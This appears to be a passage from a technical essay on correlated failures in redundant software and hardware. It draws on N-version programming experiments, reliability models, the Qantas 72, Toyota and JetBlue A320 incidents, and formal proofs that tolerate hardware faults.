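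AI systems can now write the programs much more cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs in three programming languages. It found 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs had used the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, and this mistake appeared across different languages and AI tools. Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

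*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, that share was below 30%.

### Inputs that are harder for everyone

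In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a model that explains how programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. We can again picture an urn of all the programs that teams might write for a problem. The share of them that fail on input x is θ(x), which measures how difficult that input is. The average of θ over all inputs is p, the chance that a randomly chosen program fails.

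On a given input, two separately written programs both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The variance can't be negative, so on average two programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts. They fail together more often than that unless every input is equally difficult.

Suppose p is 10⁻⁴. If every input has that difficulty, both programs fail with probability 10⁻⁸. If 1% of inputs each cause one program in a hundred to fail and the rest cause no failures, p is the same but both programs fail with probability 10⁻⁶. If 0.1% of inputs each cause one program in ten to fail and the rest cause no failures, that probability is 10⁻⁵. In the last two cases, when the first program fails, the second also fails 1% and 10% of the time, respectively. Both values are in the range that engineers use for β.

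Bev Littlewood and Doug Miller extended the model to channels that teams develop by different methods, A and B:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A × θ_B] = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance can be negative. If the 1% of inputs that are hard under method A are easy under method B, and vice versa, the two programs never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. If half of each method's hard inputs are also hard under the other, both programs fail together with probability 5 × 10⁻⁷.

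*Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software* (Salako, 2012) shows that if developers have no reason to prefer method A or B, using one for each channel is on average no worse than picking one at random and using it for both. This follows because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, so E[θ_A × θ_B] is at most the average of E[θ_A²] and E[θ_B²].

The models explain the experiments well, but they don't supply the number a safety case needs, because nobody knows θ for a real problem. *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reports that researchers have found no simple way to set an upper limit on the correlation between two channels. Assessors have to evaluate the system as a whole.

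At very low failure rates, testing can't establish how often redundant channels fail together. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives the example of three programs that each fail at 10⁻⁴ per hour and fail together at 10⁻⁵ per hour. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is over 300 times too low.

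Recording each channel's failures separately helps a little in bounding the probability that both fail together. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, an assessor knows that one channel fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and the other on 1 in 2,000, and initially considers every possible joint failure probability equally likely. During 10,000 test demands, the channels fail 10 and 5 times, but never together. The assessor can then be 95% sure that the joint failure probability is below 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. If the assessor had recorded only that the whole system never failed, the 95% bound would be 2.9 × 10⁻⁴.

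The difficulty remains when a simpler checker replaces the second channel. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, discuss a program that calculates sines and a checker that rejects any answer above 1. The checker misses wrong answers below 1, so its coverage, the share of errors it catches, depends on which errors the main program makes. Coverage measured with one program may therefore be wrong for another. Multiplying the main program's probability of failure by the checker's probability of imperfection avoids this problem, but only if the checker could plausibly be perfect.

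### What redundant hardware shares

Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that physical faults in redundant channels are independent if the channels have separate enclosures and power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding. They add that nobody can prove or test this assumption, and that it isn't reasonable for hardware design flaws.

| What the channels share | How they can fail together | Common defence |
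|---|---|---|
| Processor design | One program triggers the same erratum in every chip | Unlike processors |
| Power supply | A voltage dip corrupts or stops every channel | Separate supplies |
| Clock | A clock fault upsets the timing of every channel | Separate clocks |
| Temperature | A cooling failure overheats every channel | Separate locations and cooling |
| Radiation | All channels have more upsets at high altitude | Shielding, error correction |
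| Manufacturing batch | One process fault weakens many chips | Chips from different batches |

Even if radiation strikes on separate chips are independent, they can coincide more often than an average rate suggests. If radiation raises every channel's upset rate a hundredfold at cruising altitude, upsets in two channels within the same short interval become 10,000 times as likely. An engineer who averages the rate over time on the ground and in the air will underestimate how often upsets coincide.

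Eckhardt and Lee's formula also applies to manufacturing defects, with batches in place of inputs. Suppose one chip in 1,000 is defective, as in Google's data centres. If every batch has the same share of defective chips, two chips from one batch are both defective with probability 10⁻⁶. If all the defective chips are in 1% of batches, and 10% of the chips in those batches are defective, the probability is 10⁻⁴. Taking the two chips from different batches lowers the probability to about 10⁻⁶ again.

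The harm also depends on how the channels fail. A power failure that stops both microcontrollers on a CLEARSY railway board only stops the train, but the same event in an aircraft's flight computers could be catastrophic. The dangerous part of β is therefore probably much smaller for the railway board.

### One fault, several different readings

A single fault outside the channels can also make voting fail if it is asymmetric (also called Byzantine), like some of those in the SPIDER study. For example, a damaged part may send a voltage halfway between a digital 0 and 1, which one healthy computer reads as 0 and another as 1.

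In May 2008 this happened to a Space Shuttle during fuelling for mission STS-124. One of its four main computers disagreed with the other three, and seconds later a second computer disagreed as well. During troubleshooting the remaining two also disagreed with each other. All four computers were healthy, and engineers traced the problem to a cracked diode in a unit that passed data to them.

A single broken component caused this event, but a calculation that assumes four independent computers would treat it as several simultaneous failures and give it a negligible probability. Comparing outputs without first exchanging input values is not enough, because the vote may exclude healthy computers.

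### Unlike processors in aircraft

Popov and Strigini note that Airbus and Boeing both use redundant processors of different designs for flight-critical software. In an early example, the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps. Knight and Leveson report that the system disconnected if the outputs differed by more than a set amount for too long, and that the crew could still land safely using backup procedures.

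The later Airbus A320 has two kinds of flight-control computer, one using Motorola processors and the other Intel, with separately written software. On the Boeing 777, each of the three primary flight computers contains processors from AMD, Intel and Motorola. These processors all run the same program, translated by different compilers.

For known errata, engineers can check how much it helps to use different processor designs in redundant channels by looking for errors that the makers' lists share. The designs have to be truly different, since some errata have persisted through 11 generations of processors. Two Intel chips of different ages might therefore offer little protection.

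Using different processors should lower the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula for unknown errata, but showing by how much is very hard. Engineers would need to observe about 300 design failures of one processor, none coinciding with a failure of the other, to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% coincide. A processor fit for flight control should never produce that many. Measuring the joint failure rate directly is no easier, since showing that it is below 10⁻⁹ per hour would again take three billion hours without a joint failure.

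The software experiments are the nearest available comparison. Voting among three programs reduced failures by a factor of about 17 in Knight and Leveson's study and 30 in NASA's. Processors from rival companies may have less in common than student programs do, so the benefit could be larger. But these results don't support multiplying two small design-failure probabilities, which would imply a reduction by a factor of thousands.

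Using different processors still strengthens an argument that includes a proof. On the 777, a mistake in the common program could affect every processor, so a proof of that program would be most valuable. The different processors and compilers protect against errors that a proof of the source code doesn't cover. Suitable voting can relax the proof's hardware assumption from "this processor follows its model" to "most of these processors follow their models". The second assumption is more likely to hold, but the risk budget still needs a term for an error that the processor designs share.

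## What did the Qantas, Toyota and Airbus A320 cases show about hardware fault arguments?

A budget for hardware faults can be wrong because the fault rate is set too low, the fault model leaves out something that real hardware does, the detection coverage (the share of faults caught) is lower than engineers assumed, or the specification is wrong. Two sudden dives by Airbus aircraft and a fatal car crash have led people to look for all of these errors.

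### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of the three units that supply its flight computers with airspeed, altitude and similar data began mixing false values with correct ones. Two minutes later the nose dropped without any command from the pilots, and almost everyone who wasn't strapped in hit the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), counts at least 119 injured among the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

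The harmful values were for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the flight-control computers push the nose down. The true angle was about 2 degrees, but the faulty unit kept sending short spikes of 50.6 degrees.

The computers compared the three units' readings 25 times a second. If one unit differed too much from the middle reading for more than a second, they ignored it for the rest of the flight. They normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either of those jumped away from the middle reading, they kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next average without checking it for a jump. The table shows how two spikes could get through, using half a second as an example length for the first.

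| Time since the first spike began | Unit 1 | Units 2 and 3 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 to 0.5 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 0.5 to 1.2 seconds | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 seconds, during a second spike | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° (average of units 1 and 2) |
| After the second spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° |

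Neither spike lasted long enough for the computers to reject unit 1. Airbus's simulations reproduced the dive if the second spike continued for 0.4 seconds after the holding period ended. At 26 degrees, two protective functions together moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees. The captain pulled back at once, but this had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The aircraft lost 690 feet.

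The A330 had three redundant primary flight-control computers, each with two channels running software that separate teams had written from one specification. Both channels therefore accepted the second spike. The channels read the data at slightly different moments, so the first computer detected a mismatch between them and gave up control of the elevators. But the other primary computers used the same algorithm, and one of them commanded a second dive less than three minutes after the first.

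Airbus introduced the weakness while fixing an earlier problem. It had started with the A320's algorithm, which had no holding period. On a test flight in December 1991, the two sensors on the right side of an A340 temporarily gave wrong readings at the same time and outvoted the correct one on the left. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm, which the A330 and A340 share, and added the 1.2-second hold. It reviewed, simulated and tested the new version but did not find the problem with repeated spikes.

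### The missing branch in the fault tree

In its safety assessment, Airbus had foreseen that a falsely high angle could cause a dive that the crew couldn't counteract. It classed this as "hazardous", for which the rules allowed a probability of up to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, and set itself a stricter target of 10⁻⁹. The only cause Airbus found was two data units being wrong at the same time, and it calculated that the probability of this was below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

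That calculation may well have been right. Airbus had also considered spikes from a single unit but concluded that the algorithm could cope with any failure of one unit. The fault tree therefore had an AND gate for two faulty units but no branch for one unit with badly timed spikes.

By 2009 the A330 and A340 had flown more than 28 million hours, and this was the only known upset of its kind. That is a rate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which the ATSB notes was acceptable for a hazardous failure but is 36 times Airbus's own target of 10⁻⁹. With only one event, the true rate is very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁷. If the true rate had equalled Airbus's target, the chance of at least one upset would have been about 3%.

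The main error was in the fault model, and it led to a faulty specification. Whether a proof would have helped depends on what it assumed about the data units. An attempt to prove that no single unit could cause a dive, whatever values it sent, would have failed, with the two spikes as a counterexample. If engineers had assumed that a faulty unit could only drift, jump to a lasting wrong value or produce an isolated spike, the proof could have succeeded, because the algorithm handled all of those faults, but the aircraft would still have dived.

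### Did a particle strike start the spikes?

Many of the spikes arose because the data unit's processor attached the value of one quantity to the label of another, so an altitude could be sent labelled as an angle. The behaviour continued until someone switched the unit off, after which it worked normally. Extensive tests found nothing wrong with it. This looks like a transient fault, but the ATSB never established what triggered it. Investigators judged that a software bug, corrupted software, an ordinary hardware fault, heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference were all unlikely triggers. They had too little evidence to decide whether a particle strike was responsible.

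Some evidence makes a particle strike plausible. The processor module had no error-correcting memory. In a 2005 test, a neutron beam corrupted the software of a unit with the same type of module after about a minute. After the accident, the maker estimated that particles would upset such a module about once in 51,000 hours, or roughly 20,000 FIT.

The lack of data spikes in the 2005 test and the normal radiation levels on the Qantas flight are only weak evidence against radiation as the cause. Units of this model had flown 128 million hours with only three known episodes of data spikes. At the maker's estimated rate, they would have had about 2,500 upsets in that time, or more than 800 for each episode. A short beam test could easily miss such a rare effect. The test also included only one run with that type of module, and the test's neutrons had less energy than many of those in the atmosphere.

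An expert told the investigators that the best test would be to put the affected units in a beam with a wide range of energies. The unit's maker and Airbus didn't think this worthwhile, partly because they expected more common failures, such as a complete shutdown, to happen first and hide the rare one.

Three episodes in 128 million hours give an average of 23 FIT, but two of the three occurred in the same unit, in September 2006 and October 2008. About 8,000 units were in operation, so if every unit had been equally likely to fail, the chance of any two episodes sharing a unit would have been about 1 in 2,700. The ATSB concluded that the affected units probably had some hardware weakness that made them susceptible to a rare trigger. Defective chips in data centres similarly account for far more than their share of errors.

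Service records can miss such a unit. Qantas followed normal industry practice and left a fault out of a unit's history if mechanics had dealt with it without removing the unit. The location of failures can also suggest the wrong cause. All three episodes happened within 1,000 kilometres of Learmonth in Western Australia, which is near a powerful naval radio transmitter. Investigators calculated that the unit's design could withstand 25,000 times the current that the transmitter would have induced on the day of the accident.

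The detection coverage was wrong as well. The ATSB found that the unit's built-in tests did not effectively detect the false air data or mark it as invalid. The maker later reviewed the effect of particle strikes and concluded that they would not raise the rate of undetected failures, because the built-in tests caught every relevant failure in its analysis. But that analysis had not included the data spikes, and even a coverage figure of 100% applies only to the faults analysed.

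ATSB's *Air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU) failure* records that the unit's maker examined a wide range of possible mechanisms but could not identify the exact one. Airbus could still fix the aircraft by redesigning the flight computer's algorithm to reject repeated spikes, whatever their cause. The unit's maker also improved the built-in tests. According to ATSB, regulators had no specific certification requirements for particle strikes at the time.

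### Toyota and the search for an electronic cause

In the Toyotas at issue, the accelerator pedal sends an electrical signal to a computer, which opens the engine's throttle with a motor. After many drivers reported that their cars had sped up by themselves, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked NASA to look for an electronic cause.

For NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011), engineers drew fault trees and studied how two electrical faults in the pedal sensors might combine. They inspected the software with tools that analyse code without running it, and with a model checker, which explores the possible sequences of events in a model of the software. They also exposed vehicles to electromagnetic interference. The report showed that drivers' complaints about all manufacturers'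 cars rose immediately after media attention to Toyota's investigations and recalls, so the number of complaints was a poor measure of how often the cars misbehaved.

The US Department of Transportation announced that NASA had found no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations. The only known causes were still mechanical: pedals that stuck or became trapped. According to The Legal Examiner, a law-firm blog, NASA did report electronic failures that could open the throttle by less than 5 degrees, and one that could make it jump by 15 degrees under certain conditions when combined with the driver's actions. The 15-degree failure might leave no error code.

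### The testimony in Bookout v. Toyota

In 2007, a 2005 Camry left a freeway in Oklahoma and crashed, seriously injuring its 76-year-old driver and killing the passenger. Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013) reports that Michael Barr, a software expert who testified for the plaintiffs in 2013, blamed a software malfunction and rejected the idea that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. *Toyota Case* (Yoshida, 2013) describes the trial as the first of several hundred such cases in which a jury heard extensive testimony from experts on embedded systems, the computers built into machines.

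Barr's argument centred on memory. The car's software had 24 tasks that were all meant to keep running, and one of them, which the court called Task X, controlled the throttle. *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, a reader's summary of the transcript, notes that the control board apparently had no hardware to detect and correct memory errors. Toyota's engineers had protected many variables by storing a second copy, but Barr testified that they had left out several critical ones. A single flipped bit could stop a task. Barr said a bit could be flipped by a particle strike or by a software bug such as a stack overflow, in which a program outgrows its reserved memory and overwrites other data.

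A particle strike on one particular bit is extremely unlikely, although the headline on Yoshida's article gave a "single bit flip" as the cause. Suppose one bit determines whether Task X runs, and its memory has a raw error rate of 50 FIT per megabyte, as in the healthy chip considered earlier. A megabyte has about 8 million bits, so the rate for that one bit is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ per hour. Ten million cars driven 400 hours a year for ten years would total 40 billion hours. The chance that a particle would flip that bit in any of the cars during that time is about 1 in 4,000.

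Older memory may be much more sensitive, and many other bits may be critical. With 100 times the error rate and 1,000 critical bits, the same fleet would have about 25 such events. The number of bits that can cause harm therefore matters as much as the raw fault rate, and no failure-rate handbook lists that number.

One flipped bit may also not be enough to make the car speed away. If Task X stops, the throttle stays roughly where the task last set it. A driver who is already braking has normally released the accelerator, so the throttle should be nearly closed. For the car to speed away, the task would have to stop while the throttle was open, or something else would have to corrupt the stored throttle angle too. The jury heard a version of the theory with two corruptions. Two separate particle strikes on the right bits during one drive are far too improbable to take seriously, but one software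 bug can corrupt several parts of memory. If memory corruption did cause the crash, the more likely source is a bug, which is a systematic fault that a hardware failure rate doesn't cover.

The physical evidence included about 150 feet of skid marks. Philip Koopman, an engineer who co-wrote the SPIDER study and testified for the plaintiffs, lists them in his slides on the case (Koopman, 2014) as a sign that the throttle was open while the driver braked. Skid marks are good evidence of braking, but they can't identify what opened the throttle. The jury found against Toyota, and the parties settled before jurors could consider punitive damages (Safety Research & Strategies, 2013).

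### Why NASA and the jury differed

The two conclusions contradict each other less than they seem to. NASA reported a lack of evidence for an electronic cause across many complaints, which does not prove that there was none. The jury had to decide which explanation of one crash was more likely. In a statement reproduced in Benjaminson (2014), Barr says that NASA never ruled out software and that Barr's team found the kind of defect NASA had looked for. Barr describes the defect as a malfunction in the main processor that opens the throttle "without operator action" and that no fail-safe reliably detects.

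The methods probably contributed as well. A model checker explores only the behavior its model allows, so it will not find a failure that starts with a corrupted variable unless analysts include memory corruption in the model. Yoshida quotes Barr as saying that there were tens of millions of untested combinations of stopped tasks, too many to try on a vehicle.

Barr's evidence is much stronger for a possible mechanism than for what happened in Oklahoma. Nobody produced a record of a flipped bit or a stopped task from the crash. But the criticism of the design doesn't depend on what caused that crash. If one corrupted variable can stop the throttle task and also disable a fail-safe, the detection coverage for that fault is close to zero, however rare the fault is. In the earlier steering example, the second processor was useful because it could act without the main one. A designer who claims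 similar protection for a throttle has to show that the backup still works when any task, or any plausible combination of tasks, has stopped.

### JetBlue Flight 1230

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark dipped suddenly in smooth air at 35,000 feet, losing about 100 feet. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the incident in a preliminary report, which Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026) reproduces. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

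BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, says the dive lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It probably happened as control passed between the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help control pitch and roll. JetBlue identified ELAC 2 as the cause and replaced it.

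Four weeks later, Airbus warned airlines of a weakness in one type of ELAC running a software version called L104. According to the warning, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the weakness could appear "in case of exposure to solar flares". In the worst case, the elevators might move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight.

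About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, according to Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025). Most only needed to return to an earlier software version, and by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the change.

### Was the Sun responsible?

Solar activity was not unusual that day. Astronomy quotes researchers at the University of Surrey, who found that the aircraft would have met only normal radiation for its altitude and called Airbus's explanation "somewhat puzzling". Visual Approach (2025), an aviation newsletter, reached a similar conclusion from satellite measurements. It also reported no known upsets during a strong solar storm on 12 November, before Airbus had told airlines to change the software. The lack of known upsets is weaker evidence, because most particle strikes do no harm and the storm was brief.

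A particle may still have been responsible. Matthew Owens, a space physicist at the University of Reading, told Astronomy that cosmic rays from outside the solar system arrive constantly and can flip bits in the same way. The particle's source matters for a risk budget. A failure that needs a solar storm can happen only on rare days, and airlines might be able to avoid it by watching space-weather forecasts, but every flight is exposed if ordinary cosmic rays are enough to cause it.

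Going back to older software can't have changed how often particles hit the chip. As Owens suggests, it presumably made the resulting error less serious. In the earlier formula, P(unsafe) is the chance of an upset multiplied by the chance that an upset does harm, and the new software raised the second number. So if a bit flip started the dive, the wrong entry in the budget was the detection coverage, or more broadly the software's ability to tolerate an error. A coverage figure measured with the older version would no longer have applied to L104.

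The NTSB's preliminary report, published on 29 January 2026, makes a weaker claim than Airbus's warning. It says Airbus identified a concern with the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor, but it doesn't mention radiation. Investigators had examined the ELACs at their maker, Thales, and sent other components for testing, and the investigation was still open. If investigators find that the bad data came from another source, the main error may be in the specification instead.

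A rough calculation helps explain why regulators acted after one event with only minor injuries. If 6,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, they log 18 million hours. One uncommanded dive in that time is a rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, well above the limit of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic failure. The actual number of hours depends on how long each aircraft had been using L104. Most such dives might be as mild as JetBlue's, but roughly 98% or more would have to be to meet the limit, and nobody had evidence of that.

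Engineers could separate the fault rate from the coverage by putting the same ELAC hardware in a neutron beam twice, once with each software version. The number of flipped bits should be about the same in both runs. If Airbus's account is broadly right, more of those flips should lead to a false elevator command in the L104 run.

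## Can a proof cover the hardware faults themselves?

A proof can allow for faults in the computer, much as a proof about the A330's algorithm could have allowed for any values from a faulty data unit. Researchers state which errors the processor may make and prove that the program still works despite them. The proof then assumes only that no other faults occur, which is weaker than assuming no faults at all and so has higher assumption coverage.

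Some researchers prove that the program gives the right result no matter which of the allowed faults occurs. Others give each operation a probability of failing and prove a lower limit on the chance that the result is right.

### Letting the processor skip an instruction

*LAPSE* (Averill, Buzzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for proving that machine code still works if the processor skips an instruction. Voltage dips and radiation can cause skips, usually by corrupting an instruction into one that has no relevant effect. The tool has to work on machine code because the source code doesn't show which instructions the processor could skip.

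One example program for RISC-V processors finds the last element of a linked list. Each element stores the address of the next one, and the last stores zero. The program has six instructions, most of which can cause harm if skipped.

| Instruction | What can happen if the processor skips it |
|---|---|
| If the list is empty, go to the end | The program reads from a meaningless address |
| Load the next element's address | On the first pass, the program uses whatever value was left in the register |
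| If that address is zero, go to the end | The program runs past the last element |
| Move to the next element | Nothing, because the program just repeats a step |
| Go back to the load | The program stops early and returns the wrong element |
| Return | The processor runs into whatever code comes next |

The remedy is to write every instruction twice, so that if the processor skips one copy, it still executes the other. The extra copy is harmless when neither is skipped, because loading the same address twice has the same result as loading it once.

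Some instructions give a different result when repeated. For example, adding 1 to a register twice adds 2. The programmer can instead put the sum in a spare register, copy it back, and duplicate both steps, which turns one instruction into four. If the register holds 7, both additions put 8 in the spare register, and both copies put 8 back in the original.

### Proving it for every possible skip

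The LAPSE tool translates machine code into a form that users can reason about in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq). It then turns each instruction into a choice between executing it and skipping it. The model doesn't determine the choice, so the proof has to cover both possibilities. Users set the maximum number of skips and the minimum number of normal instructions between them.

Covering hardware faults in the proof can add a lot of work. In a small example from Averill and colleagues, four paths through a program become twelve. In the worst case, the number of cases grows by a factor of nᵏ for n instructions and k skips, so three skips in a program of 100 instructions multiply the cases by a million. Most of the extra cases in duplicated code repeat the original argument, so the tool can apply the same proof steps to them automatically.

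Averill and colleagues tested the method on two routines from the encryption libraries OpenSSL and BearSSL. The OpenSSL routine checks whether two pieces of data are the same by comparing their bytes and recording any differences in a running result. If two passwords differ in only one byte, skipping the instruction that records this difference makes them look identical. Hardening lengthened the routine from 14 instructions to 38. An expert took an hour to prove the hardened version correct on perfect hardware, and 15 minutes to adapt the proof to allow one skipped instruction. A slightly modified proof covers two skips if they aren't consecutive, since two in a row could remove both copies of an instruction. For the BearSSL routine, which copies data only if a control value is 1, the first proof took an hour and adapting it took half an hour.

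A third program was harder to prove correct. It compares passwords three times and accepts them if at most one comparison finds a difference. The programmer can't duplicate the instructions that call the comparison routine, because RISC-V uses the same register for a routine's first input and its result, so a second call would start with the wrong input. The program relies on voting instead. If the processor skips a call, the register still holds a nonzero address, which counts as a difference, and the other two comparisons outvote it if the passwords match. The proof had to track which comparison the fault had affected. It grew from about 260 lines to 400, and the work took an intermediate user 12 hours.

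Earlier researchers proved that general protection techniques work. In 2007 Frances Perry and colleagues at Princeton designed an assembly language in which programs compute everything twice and compare the results before writing to memory. They proved that every program passing the language's automatic type check tolerates any single fault in their model. Averill and colleagues also cite a 2014 verification of a defence against skips and a 2025 method for adding verified protections to C programs. With these approaches, programmers don't have to write a new proof for each program. LAPSE takes more work, but it also shows that the program computes the right answer, which fault tolerance alone doesn't guarantee.

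### Checking the voters in a chip

Formal tools can also check redundancy built into a chip. In *Fault Proof*, Traskov, Ehrenberg and colleagues analysed a communications circuit that uses triple redundancy and majority voters. Their tool compares two copies of the circuit, one with a fault. It searches all permitted inputs and fault times for a case where the voters pass on a wrong value.

The tool checked 2,648 possible fault locations in the circuit's clock generator and proved that the voters block a transient fault in any of them. This took about four and a half hours. A simulation with four test cases took 12 minutes but detected just 55% of the faults. Simulation can miss a fault because it injects the fault at one chosen moment, when it may have no effect.

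Traskov and colleagues then allowed faults anywhere in the circuit, including the voters. Faults were contained at only 92.2% of 12,963 locations, because nothing corrects a fault that occurs after the vote. For the 267 storage elements alone, the share was 87.6%.

The choice between these percentages can determine whether a design passes. Suppose the circuit has transient faults at a total rate of 100 FIT. If they are spread evenly over all locations, up to 7.8 FIT can escape, which meets the strictest automotive target of 10 FIT. If they all strike storage elements, up to 12.4 FIT can escape and the design fails. The figure for storage elements is probably the better guide to particle strikes, because transient faults in the logic between them usually have a negligible effect, according to Traskov and colleagues. Engineers therefore still need failure data to weight the faults that the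 formal analysis shows can escape.

### Making the fault model replaceable

*Verifying Programs Under Custom Application-Specific Execution Models* (Boston, Gong and Carbin, 2018) presents Leto, a verification tool whose fault model is separate code that users can replace. One model allows a single multiplication per run to go wrong and return any result. Another limits how far the wrong result can be from the right one.

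Leto compares a run that has faults with one that doesn't. Under the second model, for example, it can prove that every number in a list of products stays within the error limit. This is useful for algorithms that correct themselves, such as the Jacobi method, which solves a set of equations by repeatedly improving a guess. A wrong number only adds rounds, and the number of added rounds grows with the logarithm of the error, so a limit on the error also limits the delay.

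Boston and colleagues point out that guarantees for self-correcting algorithms hold only if the hardware's faults match the fault model. If the model assumes that no error is larger than 1 and a faulty multiplier returns 0 instead of 1,000, the proof no longer applies. About half the wrong values in the GPU simulation described earlier were zeros. The model that allows any wrong result would cover a zero, but it allows only one wrong result per run, and a permanently defective multiplier may produce many.

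### Proving a probability

Some programs can tolerate errors if they are rare enough. *Verifying Quantitative Reliability of Programs That Execute on Unreliable Hardware* (Carbin, Misailovic and Rinard, 2013) presents Rely, a programming language for chips that save energy by letting some operations fail. A hardware specification gives the probability that each operation works, and the programmer states how reliable the result must be. Rely then checks whether the program meets that requirement.

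A result is right if the inputs are right and every operation works. If failures are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities. Das and Dey (2024), in *Probabilistic Interval Analysis of Unreliable Programs*, illustrate the rule with the statement x = x + 3. The processor reads x, adds 3 and writes the result. In Rely's example hardware, reads from the less reliable memory and arithmetic operations each fail once in ten million times, and writes never fail. If R is the probability that x is right,

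R(after) = R(before) × (1 − 10⁻⁷) × (1 − 10⁻⁷) × 1

If x had a 99% chance of being right before, it has a 98.99998% chance afterward.

When a branch depends on an unreliable comparison, the program can take the wrong path and leave a variable with the wrong value. Rely therefore multiplies the reliability of every variable that either branch might change by the comparison's reliability. When a program can take several paths, Rely uses the reliability of the least reliable one.

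A longer example comes from a video encoder. The routine compares a block of 16 × 16 pixels with 20 earlier blocks and returns the number of the most similar one. For each pixel it makes seven unreliable reads, one subtraction, one multiplication and one addition, or ten steps that can fail. With 5,120 pixels, that is 51,200 steps. Keeping track of the best match adds four steps for each block, or 80 in total. The probability that everything works is

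(1 − 10⁻⁷)^51,280 ≈ 0.994885

which meets the programmer's requirement of 0.99.

### Dropping independence and fixed loops

Smith, Hsu and Albarghouthi (2018), in *Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability*, analysed the same routine with the union bound, so their result holds even if failures are correlated. Their tool automatically proved that the chance of any failure is at most

1.4 × 10⁻⁶ × number of blocks × height × width

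For 20 blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, the formula gives 0.0072, compared with Rely's 0.0051. Dropping independence explains very little of the difference, since it raises Rely's figure only from 0.005115 to 0.005128. The formula's result is higher because it allows for 14 failures per pixel instead of ten, probably because it counts each block's four extra steps once for every pixel so that it also holds for single-pixel blocks.

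In return, the formula works for problems of any size. A designer can see at once that 25 blocks would still meet the 0.99 requirement, while 20 blocks of 32 × 32 pixels would have a guaranteed reliability of only about 0.97.

Rely also requires a maximum number of iterations for each loop. Without one, it assigns a reliability of zero to any value that the loop keeps updating with unreliable operations. *Quantitative Analysis of Assertion Violations in Probabilistic Programs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that avoids this for some loops that are certain to finish eventually. In one example, a counter starts at 1 and stops at 100, moving up with probability 3/4 and down with probability 1/4. It gains half a step per round on average, so it needs about 198 rounds. If the hardware fails once in ten million rounds, the chance of a failure before the end should be about 2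 × 10⁻⁵. The method automatically proves a reliability of at least 0.99998.

All these proofs take the failure probability of each operation as given. The examples use 10⁻⁷, which describes deliberately unreliable hardware. With that failure probability, a processor performing a billion operations a second would make 100 errors a second. At the same speed, the healthy chip considered earlier, with 5.1 FIT of harmful errors, would make one harmful error in about 7 × 10²⁰ operations.

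Researchers can sometimes derive the probability of a hardware fault from physics. *Formal Analysis of Soft Errors using Theorem Proving* (Abbasi, Hasan and Tahar, 2013) uses a proof assistant to analyse how thermal noise can make a memory circuit read a stored 0 as a 1. The proof replaces an assumed error rate with the assumption that the noise follows a bell curve. Engineers can check that assumption by measuring voltages, but other causes of error, such as particle strikes, need their own models.

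### What remains in the budget

A proof that covers certain faults removes them from the risk budget and leaves two terms:

P(unsafe) ≤ P(a fault of another kind) + P(more faults than the proof allows)

Suppose a processor has random faults at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour during a ten-hour flight, half of them act as single skips, and the program is proven to tolerate one skip. The first term is then 5 × 10⁻⁶. The second is at most the chance of two or more faults, which is 5 × 10⁻¹¹ if they occur independently. Proving tolerance of a second skip could multiply the number of cases by another factor of n but would barely change the total. Showing that 90% of faults act as single skips, rather than half, would cut the total fivefold.

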